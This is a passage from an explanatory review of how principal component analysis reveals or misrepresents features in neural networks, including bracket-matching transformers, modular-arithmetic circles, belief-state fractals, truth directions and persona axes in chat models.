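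### Transformers and exceptions

Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The transformers took strings of letters as input and produced eight properties of them in sequence. Just before the decoder's output, simple properties such as an exact match to a letter sequence accounted for more variance than parity-like ones, and properties produced early accounted for more than those produced late. The output order was random, so it was unrelated to the properties' difficulty or usefulness.

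The dominant feature also depended on the layer. In transformers trained to answer questions about nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while the type of the first bracket explained the most at the end of the decoder. PCA on a single layer could therefore give a biased picture of what the whole network computes.

On simple English sentences, the number of possible values a feature had also affected how much variance it accounted for. The identity of a noun, which has many possible values, accounted for much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Interpretability researchers might hope to find a feature like grammatical number in a leading PC.

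The bias could disappear, or even tip slightly towards the hard feature, in multilayer perceptrons trained with Adam and with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. This happened only once training had fully converged. Earlier in training, the easy feature still dominated even when the network already computed the hard one well on new inputs. The letter-string transformers kept the usual bias even with dropout. Developers rarely train large models to full convergence, so the experimenters expect these models to resemble the earlier stage, but they did not test any.

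Image classifiers showed a clearer exception. Ordinary convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape favoured colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, favoured shape, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When each picture also contained two irrelevant objects, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. Because the order can reverse like this, researchers can't correct a set of PCs by assuming that complex features always come last.

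Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because reproducing a high-variance feature reduces their reconstruction error more than reproducing a low-variance one. Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers often look at the activations first to choose what to intervene on. If they use PCA to form their hypotheses, most of those hypotheses will concern high-variance features, and confirming one doesn't rule out a lower-variance feature that nobody thought to test.

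### Transformers trained on nested brackets

In the parity network, keeping too few PCs reduced accuracy on the hard feature to chance on ordinary test inputs, so the failure was easy to notice. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a failure that ordinary test inputs don't reveal.

They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. They then tested the models on predicting closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the brackets they close. To choose the right type, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

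The second layer does this with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the current and each earlier position. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the tokens with the highest scores contribute most to the layer's output. In these models, queries and keys have 32 dimensions. Plots of their leading components suggested a sensible algorithm, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the matching depth.

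Friedman and his co-authors collected the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and found their leading components with a singular value decomposition. They then projected every query and key onto the first few directions and let the model continue from there. They compared the simplified model with the original on three kinds of string:

- Strings with a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly 100 percent of the original model's predictions.
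- Strings with patterns that never occurred in training. The original model was almost perfect on these, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it.
- Strings with deeper nesting than in training. The original was right about 75 percent of the time. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified version failed on cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled.

The familiar strings were all short (at most 30 tokens), which could have made them easier. Friedman and his co-authors therefore separated the new patterns into short and long strings. The simplified models attended to wrong positions on the short ones too.

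Matching brackets always enclose an even number of tokens, so whether the depth is odd or even is a useful clue for finding a match, and it appears clearly in the third component. When the simplified model made an error, it usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions too early. It had kept the distinction between odd and even depths, but without the missing dimensions it represented depth less precisely than the original model.

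The dot product shows how a small dimension can have a large effect. Written in coordinates along the 32 singular vectors, the score is

q·k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₃₂k₃₂

and keeping four dimensions discards the last 28 terms. These may be small on average, but if two opening brackets have nearly the same score on the first four terms, the discarded ones decide which bracket wins. Strings on which such near-ties are rare will not expose the loss.

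### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models and fitted the components on Java, then simplified one attention head at a time (each layer has several of these attention units, which work in parallel). The simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions they tried.

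The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. One head stood out when the experimenters reduced its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16. The model's predictions for repeated words then agreed with the original's 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent on another language. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. This copying requires matching one particular earlier word, so it plausibly needs more precision than predicting whitespace, where the gap was small.

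Friedman and his co-authors offer two explanations for these gaps. The new inputs may vary along directions in which the data used to fit the components hardly varied. In that case, fitting the components to a broader dataset should help. Or the fitting data may contain the relevant feature only weakly, as with parity, and then the remedy is to keep more components.

Some of their other results fit the first explanation. On a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, they found no noticeable gap for combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared only on its own in training. Earlier work had found that models which succeed on this test place "jump" close to the other verbs, so components fitted to those verbs would describe it too. There was also no gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code contains many other clues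 about which bracket comes next.

The evidence comes from small models, and the experimenters simplified only one part of the network at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger.

### Circles in modular arithmetic

PCA has done better on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. The network receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of their sum after division by p. Many networks solve this by placing the numbers on circles. The number a gets the coordinates

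(cos(2πfa/p), sin(2πfa/p))

where the frequency f says how many times the numbers run around the circle between 0 and p. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circular structure and calls it a robust regularity. A rival theory of classifiers predicts that p answers should spread over p − 1 dimensions, whereas a circle takes up two.

PCA suits this task unusually well because every number occurs equally often. Each circle therefore gives two equal eigenvalues, as the circle of months does, and the coordinates of circles with different frequencies are uncorrelated. If the circles also lie in perpendicular planes and differ in size, each pair of PCs with equal eigenvalues spans one circle, and plotting the pair shows it.

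The theory also predicts that PCA can mix two circles of the same size, because their four eigenvalues are equal. Even when PCA separates the circles, plotting a PC from one against a PC from the other gives a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes a network in which only the first ten PCs were significant, enough for five circles, and reports that a Fourier transform revealed the circles better than PCA did. Unlike PCA, a Fourier transform uses the order of the numbers.

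*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applied PCA to clusters of first-layer neurons instead of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers). In three architectures, the first two PCs explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the activations formed a disc. In a fourth architecture, which receives the two numbers separately, the activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Four PCs each explained about 25 percent of the variance there, and because these shares are nearly equal, the individual PCs mean little.

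Not every network produces circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports many embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional Lissajous curves. The researchers set these aside for later study and selected circular networks using a score based on the first four PCs. Because of this selection, their successes can't show how often PCA gives a readable picture. *Learning to grok* (2024) reports circles in the embeddings of two-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but not in those of four-layer transformers. The deeper models may lack circles, or they may build a similar structure somewhere that PCA of the embeddings would miss.

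Even a perfect circle leaves open how the network does the addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two proposed mechanisms that start from the same circle. In the "clock", the network adds the two angles. In the "pizza", it averages the two points, and the average equals

cos(π(a − b)/p) · (cos(π(a + b)/p), sin(π(a + b)/p))

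for frequency 1. The direction of this point depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b, so the points fill a disc. PCA of the embeddings would look the same for both mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single more general algorithm, and the circles alone don't settle that either.

A single circle also gives an incomplete account of the computation. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the score of the correct answer is proportional to cos 0 = 1, and the scores of the adjacent answers are proportional to cos(2π/59), or about 0.994, so the network could easily confuse them. A second circle with another frequency places those neighbours further apart, and McCracken and his co-authors prove that the separation between right and wrong answers improves as frequencies are added. They report that the first detailed study of these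 transformers found three to eight frequencies. A network reduced to its clearest pair of PCs would therefore add much less reliably, even though a plot of that pair looks convincing.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Modular addition has a simple geometry. Sequences from a hidden Markov model provide a more complicated one that can still be worked out in advance. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a state that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a visible token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current one. The best possible predictor keeps track of its belief, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and updates it after each token x by Bayes' rule:

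new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

η is the old belief, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one particular state to another. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose a process whose possible beliefs form an intricate fractal in this triangle, so that finding the same shape in the residual stream would be hard to explain as coincidence.

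They trained a transformer to predict the tokens and found the fractal in a two-dimensional plane of its 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the plane to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

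Shai and colleagues found this plane with linear regression, using the correct belief for each input as the label. Their result shows that the residual stream contains the belief in linear form, but PCA might not find the plane, because regression can recover a direction with very little variance.

A second process has 36 distinct belief states, several of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The final layer's activations did not represent all 36, but the combined activations of all the layers did. A network can discard a distinction between belief states once it no longer affects the next prediction, and PCA on the final layer alone would then miss that distinction.

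### The same beliefs in a pretrained model

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for such beliefs in Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model with 28 layers and 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream. Without training it on the task, they prompted it with long sequences from a hidden Markov model, and its predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew.

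At each layer they fitted PCA to the activations, kept the first k coordinates, and used regression to predict the correct belief from those coordinates alone. They scored the predictions on sequences they had held out. For a process with three hidden states, the results depended on k and on the layer:

| PCs kept | Share of the 2,048 dimensions | Recovery of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 percent | good in layers 0–3 and 20–26, weaker in between |
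| 243 | 12 percent | nearly perfect from layer 1 onward |

A belief over three states can be described with two numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1, so nine PCs are more than enough to represent it. In the middle layers, much of the belief must therefore lie outside the nine directions of highest variance. Even where recovery was good, the reconstructed fractal remained noisy.

Regression can recover information that the model never uses, so Dai and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces some or all of one input's activation with the corresponding values from another input and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. They replaced the whole activation, replaced only its first eight PCs, or made the smallest change that would alter the belief estimated by their regression. They ran these tests on two processes with four hidden states each, one in which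 accurate prediction required a long memory and one in which the latest token was nearly enough.

All three patches could steer the predictions in both processes. The result for the first eight PCs is the best evidence for PCA in this group of experiments, because eight directions out of 2,048 were enough to shift a pretrained model's predictions. But patching leaves the other 2,040 directions in place, so the result does not show that the model could work without them.

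What the PCs contained also clearly differed from what the model used in some cases. With the long-memory process, regression recovered the belief well from layers 0 to 2, but replacing even the whole activation there failed to steer the prediction. Later layers can still read the earlier tokens at their own positions, which may be why changing one position had so little effect. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, performed poorly on the task, and patching its activations had no effect even though they also contained the belief in readable form.

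Dai and his co-authors then tested simpler quantities that the model might be computing instead. In both processes, the first eight PCs contained a prediction based only on the latest token. Changing that prediction steered the model when the latest token was nearly enough for the task, but had essentially no effect when the task required a long memory. The most effective candidate overall was a prediction based on a short window of recent tokens. They conclude that the model approximates the best prediction without carrying out the Bayesian calculation. The correct belief can therefore be recovered from the PCs partly because it resembles what the model computes.

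### What separates the successes from the failures

Much of the difference comes from each feature's share of the variance. In modular addition, the circles account for almost all the variance because the network has only one task and the inputs contain nothing else. The parity feature appeared alongside an easier feature that took up ten times as much variance. The Qwen prompts resemble modular addition in that each sequence contained only a handful of symbols from one process. The same eight PCs might matter much less in ordinary text, where many other features vary.

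The range of inputs also matters. McCracken and his co-authors used every possible pair of numbers, so there were no new kinds of input left to test. Dai and his co-authors drew their training and test sequences from the same process, as their method requires. The bracket models failed on strings unlike those used for fitting, and nobody can list every possible input to a language model. A good match on held-out data of the same kind is therefore weak evidence of a good match on new kinds of text.

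The experiments also used different tests. Most of the successes come from checking whether a known structure is visible or recoverable in the leading PCs, while the failures come from deleting all the other PCs and checking whether the network still works. A network could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a modular addition network might show a clear circle in its leading PCs but stop working when reduced to that circle alone. Some of the difference between the modular arithmetic and bracket results may therefore be due to the choice of test.

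Finally, the successes relied on information that PCA doesn't use. Researchers recognised the circles because they knew the order of the numbers, and they found the beliefs by supplying the correct answer for every input. PCA narrowed the search to a few directions, but researchers needed these labels to identify what the directions meant. Most features of ordinary text have no such labels.

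## What principal components look like in trained language models

Researchers apply PCA to trained language models in two ways. Some collect activations from general text, such as books, and look for the directions along which the activations vary most. Others write prompts that differ in one chosen respect, such as which day of the week they mention, and look for directions that track that difference. Both groups call what they find "leading principal components", though the two kinds have little in common. Components from general text mostly reflect how the model handles any text. The well-known results on truth, time and character come from the second method.

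### The first token and the outlier coordinates

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran GPT-2 and Llama-7B on passages from books written before 1919. In both models, the vector at the first position of a passage was far longer than the vectors after it. Which token came first hardly mattered in Llama, where the vast majority of tokens in the vocabulary produced very long vectors when fed in one at a time. The vectors become long after the first few layers and shrink again near the output.

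Sun and colleagues described this effect in 2024 as "massive activations". According to Ning and colleagues, one of its functions is to act as a bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input text.

Suppose a passage has 1,024 tokens, and the first token's vector is 50 times as long as the others and points the same way in every passage. If the other vectors have length 1, the squared lengths add up to 50² + 1,023 = 3,523, and the first token contributes 2,500 of that. One direction then explains about 71 percent of the variance, but it only shows whether a token comes first. Subtracting the average hardly changes the figure, because first tokens are rare. An investigator who kept enough PCs to explain 70 percent of the variance would keep only this one and discard all information about the text.

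Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some coordinates of the residual stream have extreme values. These coordinates, sometimes called rogue dimensions, cause a related problem. If one coordinate out of 1,280 has a standard deviation 30 times that of the others and is uncorrelated with them, it accounts for 900/(900 + 1,279), or 41 percent, of the variance, and PC1 lies along that coordinate. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation solves this but makes the PCs depend on the coordinate axes.

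Ning and his co-authors often leave out the first token or rescale every vector to length 1. Rescaling also helps when they pool several layers, because later layers have longer vectors and would otherwise dominate. They don't centre the data, because they want to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PCA returns the eigenvectors of C + μμᵀ instead of C, where C is the covariance matrix and μ is the average activation. If μ is long, the first component points roughly along it and describes what the activations share rather than how they differ. Two groups that plot "PC1" of the same model can get different directions just because they prepared the data differently.

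### Position in the passage

Even without the first token, the principal components still reflect position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector. Ning and colleagues averaged the activations at each position over all passages and over the middle layers, fitted six components, and plotted all 15 pairs of components. The positions formed a winding, helix-like curve in every plot.

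Llama encodes position by rotating the queries and keys inside its attention heads, rather than by adding such a vector. The early positions still formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones, though only in the first few components. This pattern may come from the rotations, or it may arise because attention draws on more earlier tokens as a passage goes on, which makes its outputs more alike. Ning and his co-authors say they can't tell from the plots which explanation is right.

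These plots show the shape of the position signal but exaggerate its size, because the averaging favored position even though the text was general. Averaging over 128 independent passages, as was done for GPT-2, divides the variance due to the passages' content by 128 and leaves the variance due to position unchanged. A position signal that made up 1 percent of the raw variance would make up about 56 percent after averaging.

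They also examined each block's output before it was added to the residual stream. Attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions across the middle layers of both models, a separation they believe nobody had documented before. Running PCA on both kinds of output together could easily produce a leading PC that mainly separates the two.

Token frequency should also affect the principal components. Rare features contribute little variance, while a few very common tokens, such as commas and "the", make up a large part of any English text. Other things being equal, a direction that separates these tokens from the rest should capture more variance than one that marks a rare topic. This follows from how variance is calculated, not from measurements of a particular model.

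### Variance and the next-token prediction

This would matter little if the leading PCs also determined what the model writes. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's vector in the final matrix. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) calls the currently predicted token's vector the prediction direction and measures its angle to the principal axes of variance in ten instruction-tuned models, using structured prompts rather than general text.

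| Prompts | Average angle over all layers | Angle at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 224 questions with one-token answers | 84° | about 73° |
| 96 openings of stories | 87° | about 82° |
| 84 mixed prompts (several languages, code, mathematics) | 86° | about 81° |

Guda concludes that models keep most of their variation separate from the prediction. The angles are weak evidence for this, because almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an average angle of about 89 degrees with any one axis and about 87 degrees with the space spanned by ten axes. The prediction direction is no further from the leading PCs than a random direction would be, and at the last layer it is clearly closer.

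The result is a reason not to treat PC1 as the direction that decides the next token, but the leading PCs can still matter. At 84 degrees, about a tenth of any movement along a PC reaches the token's score, which can be a lot if the PC has a large variance. Later layers can also convert what a PC carries into something that affects the output, and Guda reports that disturbing high-variance directions changed the generated text immediately.

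Prompt wording can also dominate the top components, as in Guda's experiment with short-answer questions. He used 14 questions, each in 16 versions that had the same answer but differed in phrasing, output format and amount of irrelevant preamble. He removed the prediction direction from the activations and then ran PCA. He describes the directions with the most variance as tracking the surface form, and the next group as encoding which question the prompt contains.

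He counted the dimensions in use with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which equals k when k eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. For the highest-variance group it averaged about 4 on the short-answer questions and about 14 on the story openings. It showed no correlation with the width of the model, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. A statement such as "this layer has only four important components" may therefore say more about the prompts than about the layer.

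### How chosen prompts change the components

Suppose an investigator sorts activations into groups, for instance by the day of the week that a prompt mentions. The covariance matrix then splits exactly into two parts:

C = C_between + C_within

C_between is the covariance of the group averages, weighted by group size. C_within is the average covariance inside the groups, which contains everything else that varies. PCA on general text uses the sum of the two, and C_within is usually much larger than the contribution of any one property.

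Investigators can shrink C_within by using prompts that differ only in the property of interest, or remove it by running PCA on the group averages. Both are legitimate ways to study a property in detail. But the explained variance is then a fraction of only the variance the investigator kept, so a high value does not measure how prominent the property is in the model's ordinary activity.

### True and false statements

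In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent simple statements that are clearly true or false. They used visualisations, probes (classifiers trained on activations) and causal experiments, and found evidence that models represent truth linearly once they are large enough. PCA receives no labels, so true and false statements would not form separate clusters in a PCA plot unless the model's activations varied with truth.

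But the choice of statements made it much easier for PCA to separate true from false. Equal numbers of true and false statements maximize the variance due to this distinction, and if all the statements have the same form, little else can vary. PCA displayed a distinction that the researchers had built into the data. To identify the truth direction itself, they used mass-mean probing, a labeled method based on the difference in means between true and false statements. They report that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes do.

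Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why such a direction might exist. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which statements tend to appear with others of the same truth value, so recognising a false statement helps the network predict what follows. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but linearly separated true statements from false ones only much later. If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, the direction may be hard to tell apart from one that represents how reliable the source is in general.

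### A leading component that followed the wrong feature

People can't reliably label answers they can't check, which makes it hard to use labels to find out what a model knows beyond that point. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The version that uses PCA has three steps.

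1. Normalise the "Yes" activations by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and do the same for the "No" activations.
2. Subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair.
3. Run PCA on the differences and sort the questions by the sign of their coordinate on PC1.

Burns et al. report that PC1 often corresponds to truth-like features. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead trains a probe so that the probabilities it assigns to an answer and its opposite add up to one. A later analysis of their figures found PCA roughly 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS.

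In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested what these methods find when another feature is prominent. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. PC1 of the model Chinchilla-70B sorted the reviews well without the added words. With them, its accuracy fell to chance (50 percent), and it separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead.

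The same thing happened with a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and then gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. PC1 tracked Alice's opinion rather than the review.

At first sight the subtraction should prevent this, because both prompts in a pair contain the same opinion. A small model of the activations shows why it doesn't. Let w be +1 if the prompt ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". Let r be +1 or −1 for the review and o be +1 or −1 for Alice's opinion, and suppose that

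x = w a + r b + o c + wr d + wo e

The vector d marks agreement between the answer and the review, and e marks agreement between the answer and Alice. Subtracting the activation for w = −1 from the one for w = +1 gives

2a + 2r d + 2o e

The terms with b and c cancel, and normalisation removes 2a. If d and e are perpendicular and the opinion is independent of the review, the variances along d and e are 4‖d‖² and 4‖e‖². PC1 therefore switches from the review to Alice's opinion when e becomes longer than d, even if d has not changed. This fits the plots, where Alice's opinion split the points into two main groups and the review split each group into subgroups. The activations still contained information about the review, but it was no longer the largest source of variance.

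Alice's opinion was arguably relevant, because the prompt stated that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A model that predicts text could therefore reasonably predict that the next answer would match hers. "Banana" and "Shed", however, had no bearing on the answer.

PCA's performance also varied between tests. When Alice merely had a habit of giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, PC1 mostly followed the correct topic, while almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to read questions literally, and PCA provides no way to decide which prompt to use.

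The distracting feature can be removed first, but the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge either, and the investigator has no independent way to know when to stop removing features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the observation that Burns and colleagues' normalisation removes only the most prominent difference, the one between the two answer words. In the formula above, subtracting a separate average for each of Alice's opinions would also remove 2o e and leave the review. Work from 2026 on model personas reaches compatible advice in a different way, preferring a labelled contrast to PC1.

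### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find the best-known circle in a language model, and PCA only to plot it. They took the directions that the autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped similar ones together. For each group, they reconstructed the activations from that group's directions alone, then plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century.

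The circles usually appeared in PC2 and PC3. PC1 reflected how strongly the group was active, so the full shape resembled a cone. Engels and colleagues also scored each group on how hard it was to split into simpler parts. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circular ones ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They are unsure why they did not find interpretable shapes in more of the high-scoring groups.

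A second experiment used 49 chosen prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations. It ran PCA on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the day's name. The first two PCs now showed the circle at many layers. Only the day and the duration vary across these prompts, so the leading PCs unsurprisingly separate the days.

The order of the days and months is a real finding. If the seven days had unrelated directions, PCA would return six equal eigenvalues and no preferred arrangement. Seven points placed at random around a circle have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in the order of the week, in either direction. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

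The order of the days around the circle is good evidence that the model represents neighbouring days more similarly than distant ones, but weaker evidence that it treats the day as an angle. Suppose the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls as the distance grows. Then each row of the table of similarities is a shifted copy of the row above, and its eigenvectors are waves that run around the cycle. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and its sine and cosine versions trace a circle when plotted against each other. This pattern of similarity is therefore enough to make the first two PCs show a circle. Engels et al. intervened on the circle to test whether the model treats the day as an angle.

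### A curve that counts characters

Much of the text that language models train on has lines of a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs to compute, from tokens alone, how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

They began with a dictionary of 10 million features, which a relative of the sparse autoencoder had learned from the model. Ten of the features responded to the length of the line so far, each over its own range, such as about 35 to 55 characters. An earlier attempt to find the mechanism without the dictionary had made little progress because, they say in hindsight, they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. PCA on chosen groups has the same weakness, because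 someone has to choose the groups.

Once the researchers knew that character count was the right quantity, they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for every count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components and had a more complicated shape in the next three.

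The 95 percent is a share of the variance in C_between. If the character count accounted for 2 percent of the variance in the raw activations, these six PCs would capture 1.9 percent of that variance. PCA was used to display a structure already found with the dictionary, and nothing suggests that this structure would appear among the leading PCs of activations on general text.

PCA showed that the model represents the character count in several dimensions, which linear regression alone would have missed. Regression predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores it along a single line, but then one PC would have been enough. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 classifiers, one for each count, and ran PCA on their weights. Six components captured 82 percent of the variance, so the extra dimensions don't depend on averaging the activations.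 The researchers argue that a curve through a few dimensions makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single line would, without using a separate dimension for every count.

The shape also depends on the range of counts, so a neat shape over one range of a variable may not continue beyond it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes later experiments on a character-count curve at layer 5. When the researchers extended their comparison to the full range of 20 to 300 characters, the curve's alignment with their reference geometry dropped sharply, to an R² of 0.18 in the base model.

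### The Assistant Axis

PCA came closest to producing a discovery in a study of the characters that chat models can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used another language model to help list 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role. A different model judged how far each response stayed in character. They discarded the responses that broke character, averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role, and ran PCA on these vectors.

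PC1 ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants. For every pair of models, the role vectors' similarities to PC1 had a correlation above 0.92. Later components agreed less across models. The correlation for PC3 was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's PC3 was almost unrelated to theirs.

The most persuasive result comes from projecting the model's default character, the helpful Assistant, onto components that Lu and colleagues had computed from the role vectors alone. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles on each component, the Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of PC1, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. PC1 therefore appears to measure distance from the Assistant, although PCA used no information about which character was the default.

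The way the data was selected made this result more likely than it might seem. The researchers separated responses in which the model fully played the role from those in which it took on some of the role but still identified itself as an AI. A role with enough responses of both kinds contributed two vectors. There were only 275 roles, so the number of vectors shows how common this was.

| Model | Role vectors | Roles that must have contributed two vectors | PCs for 70 percent of the variance |
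|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | at least 173 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | at least 188 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | at least 102 | 19 |

The data thus contained a large contrast between speaking as an AI and not speaking as one, which alone could have produced the first principal component (PC1). A repetition with 240 character traits had no such division, but its PC1 ran from traits such as calm and conscientious to flippant and impulsive, which also looks like a scale of resemblance to the Assistant. This suggests that the contrast in the original data isn't the whole explanation.

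Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, the average Assistant activation minus the average activation for fully played roles, rather than as PC1. Its cosine similarity to PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. That is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. They found both directions equally effective for their interventions, but recommend the difference in means because PC1 in another model might not correspond to the Assistant.

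They also measured how much of the model's ordinary activity the persona components cover, which the studies of weekdays and character counts don't report for their subspaces. On nearly 19,000 responses from real chats, the components explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance, depending on the model. That is a substantial share for a space built from selected prompts, and it also shows how far those prompts differ from normal use. The remaining variance presumably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

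### What observation alone can establish

A plot of principal components can show that a distinction is present in the activations and how its values are arranged, as long as neither the choice of data nor PCA itself forces the arrangement. New inputs are a good way to check this. Engels and colleagues fitted a plane to Mistral 7B's activations for the seven plain day names, then projected phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" onto it. The early and late versions of each day shifted around the circle towards the previous and next day, respectively. They hadn't used those phrases to fit the plane, so the shifts can't be an artefact of the fit.

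Observing a structure in a plot can't establish that the model uses it. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B. GPT-2 may use its circle of days for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next, but the circle doesn't show what.

A plot also does not show that a group of PCs represents only one property. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found with PCA may also carry many other features in superposition. They consider this less likely for character counts, because that subspace is active at almost every token, which leaves less room for other features.

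It can be unclear what a component represents even when it separates two groups of prompts perfectly. In the experiment with Alice, PC1 may represent her opinion, or only whether the prompt contains the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive". Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results fit both explanations equally well. Distinguishing between them would require prompts in which Alice gives her view in other words, for instance by recommending the film to a friend.

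## Reading a component through text

Dey and colleagues interpreted AlexNet's components by lining up image patches and looking for what changed along the row. This display works less well for language. Text is discrete, so it can't change as gradually as a patch that becomes slightly darker, and neighbouring passages in a row tend to differ in many ways at once. People also have to read the passages one by one and remember them.

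A twenty-word excerpt may also leave out the word that produced a high coordinate. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, each patch showed everything that could influence the activation. In most language models, every earlier token can influence an activation, so the equivalent of a patch is the whole text up to that point.

### Passages along a component

The closest substitute for the row of patches is a row of passages from a large collection of text.

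1. Run the model on the texts and record the activation x at each token.
2. Compute each token's coordinate on the component, (x − μ)·v.
3. Choose several points between the lowest and highest coordinates, and show tokens near each point together with the text before them.

The AlexNet display ranks by distance in the full activation space. Ranking tokens by their coordinate on the component instead also works for components with little variance, but the top-ranked passages can differ in every other respect.

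The following example is invented. Each passage ends at the token that supplied the activation, and the coordinates are in standard deviations.

| Coordinate | Passage |
|---|---|
| −2 | lol you have to see this video |
| −1 | We drove up on Saturday and the kids loved the lake |
| 0 | The shop opens at nine and closes at six |
| +1 | The committee will publish its findings in March |
| +2 | The tenant shall remain liable for any unpaid rent |

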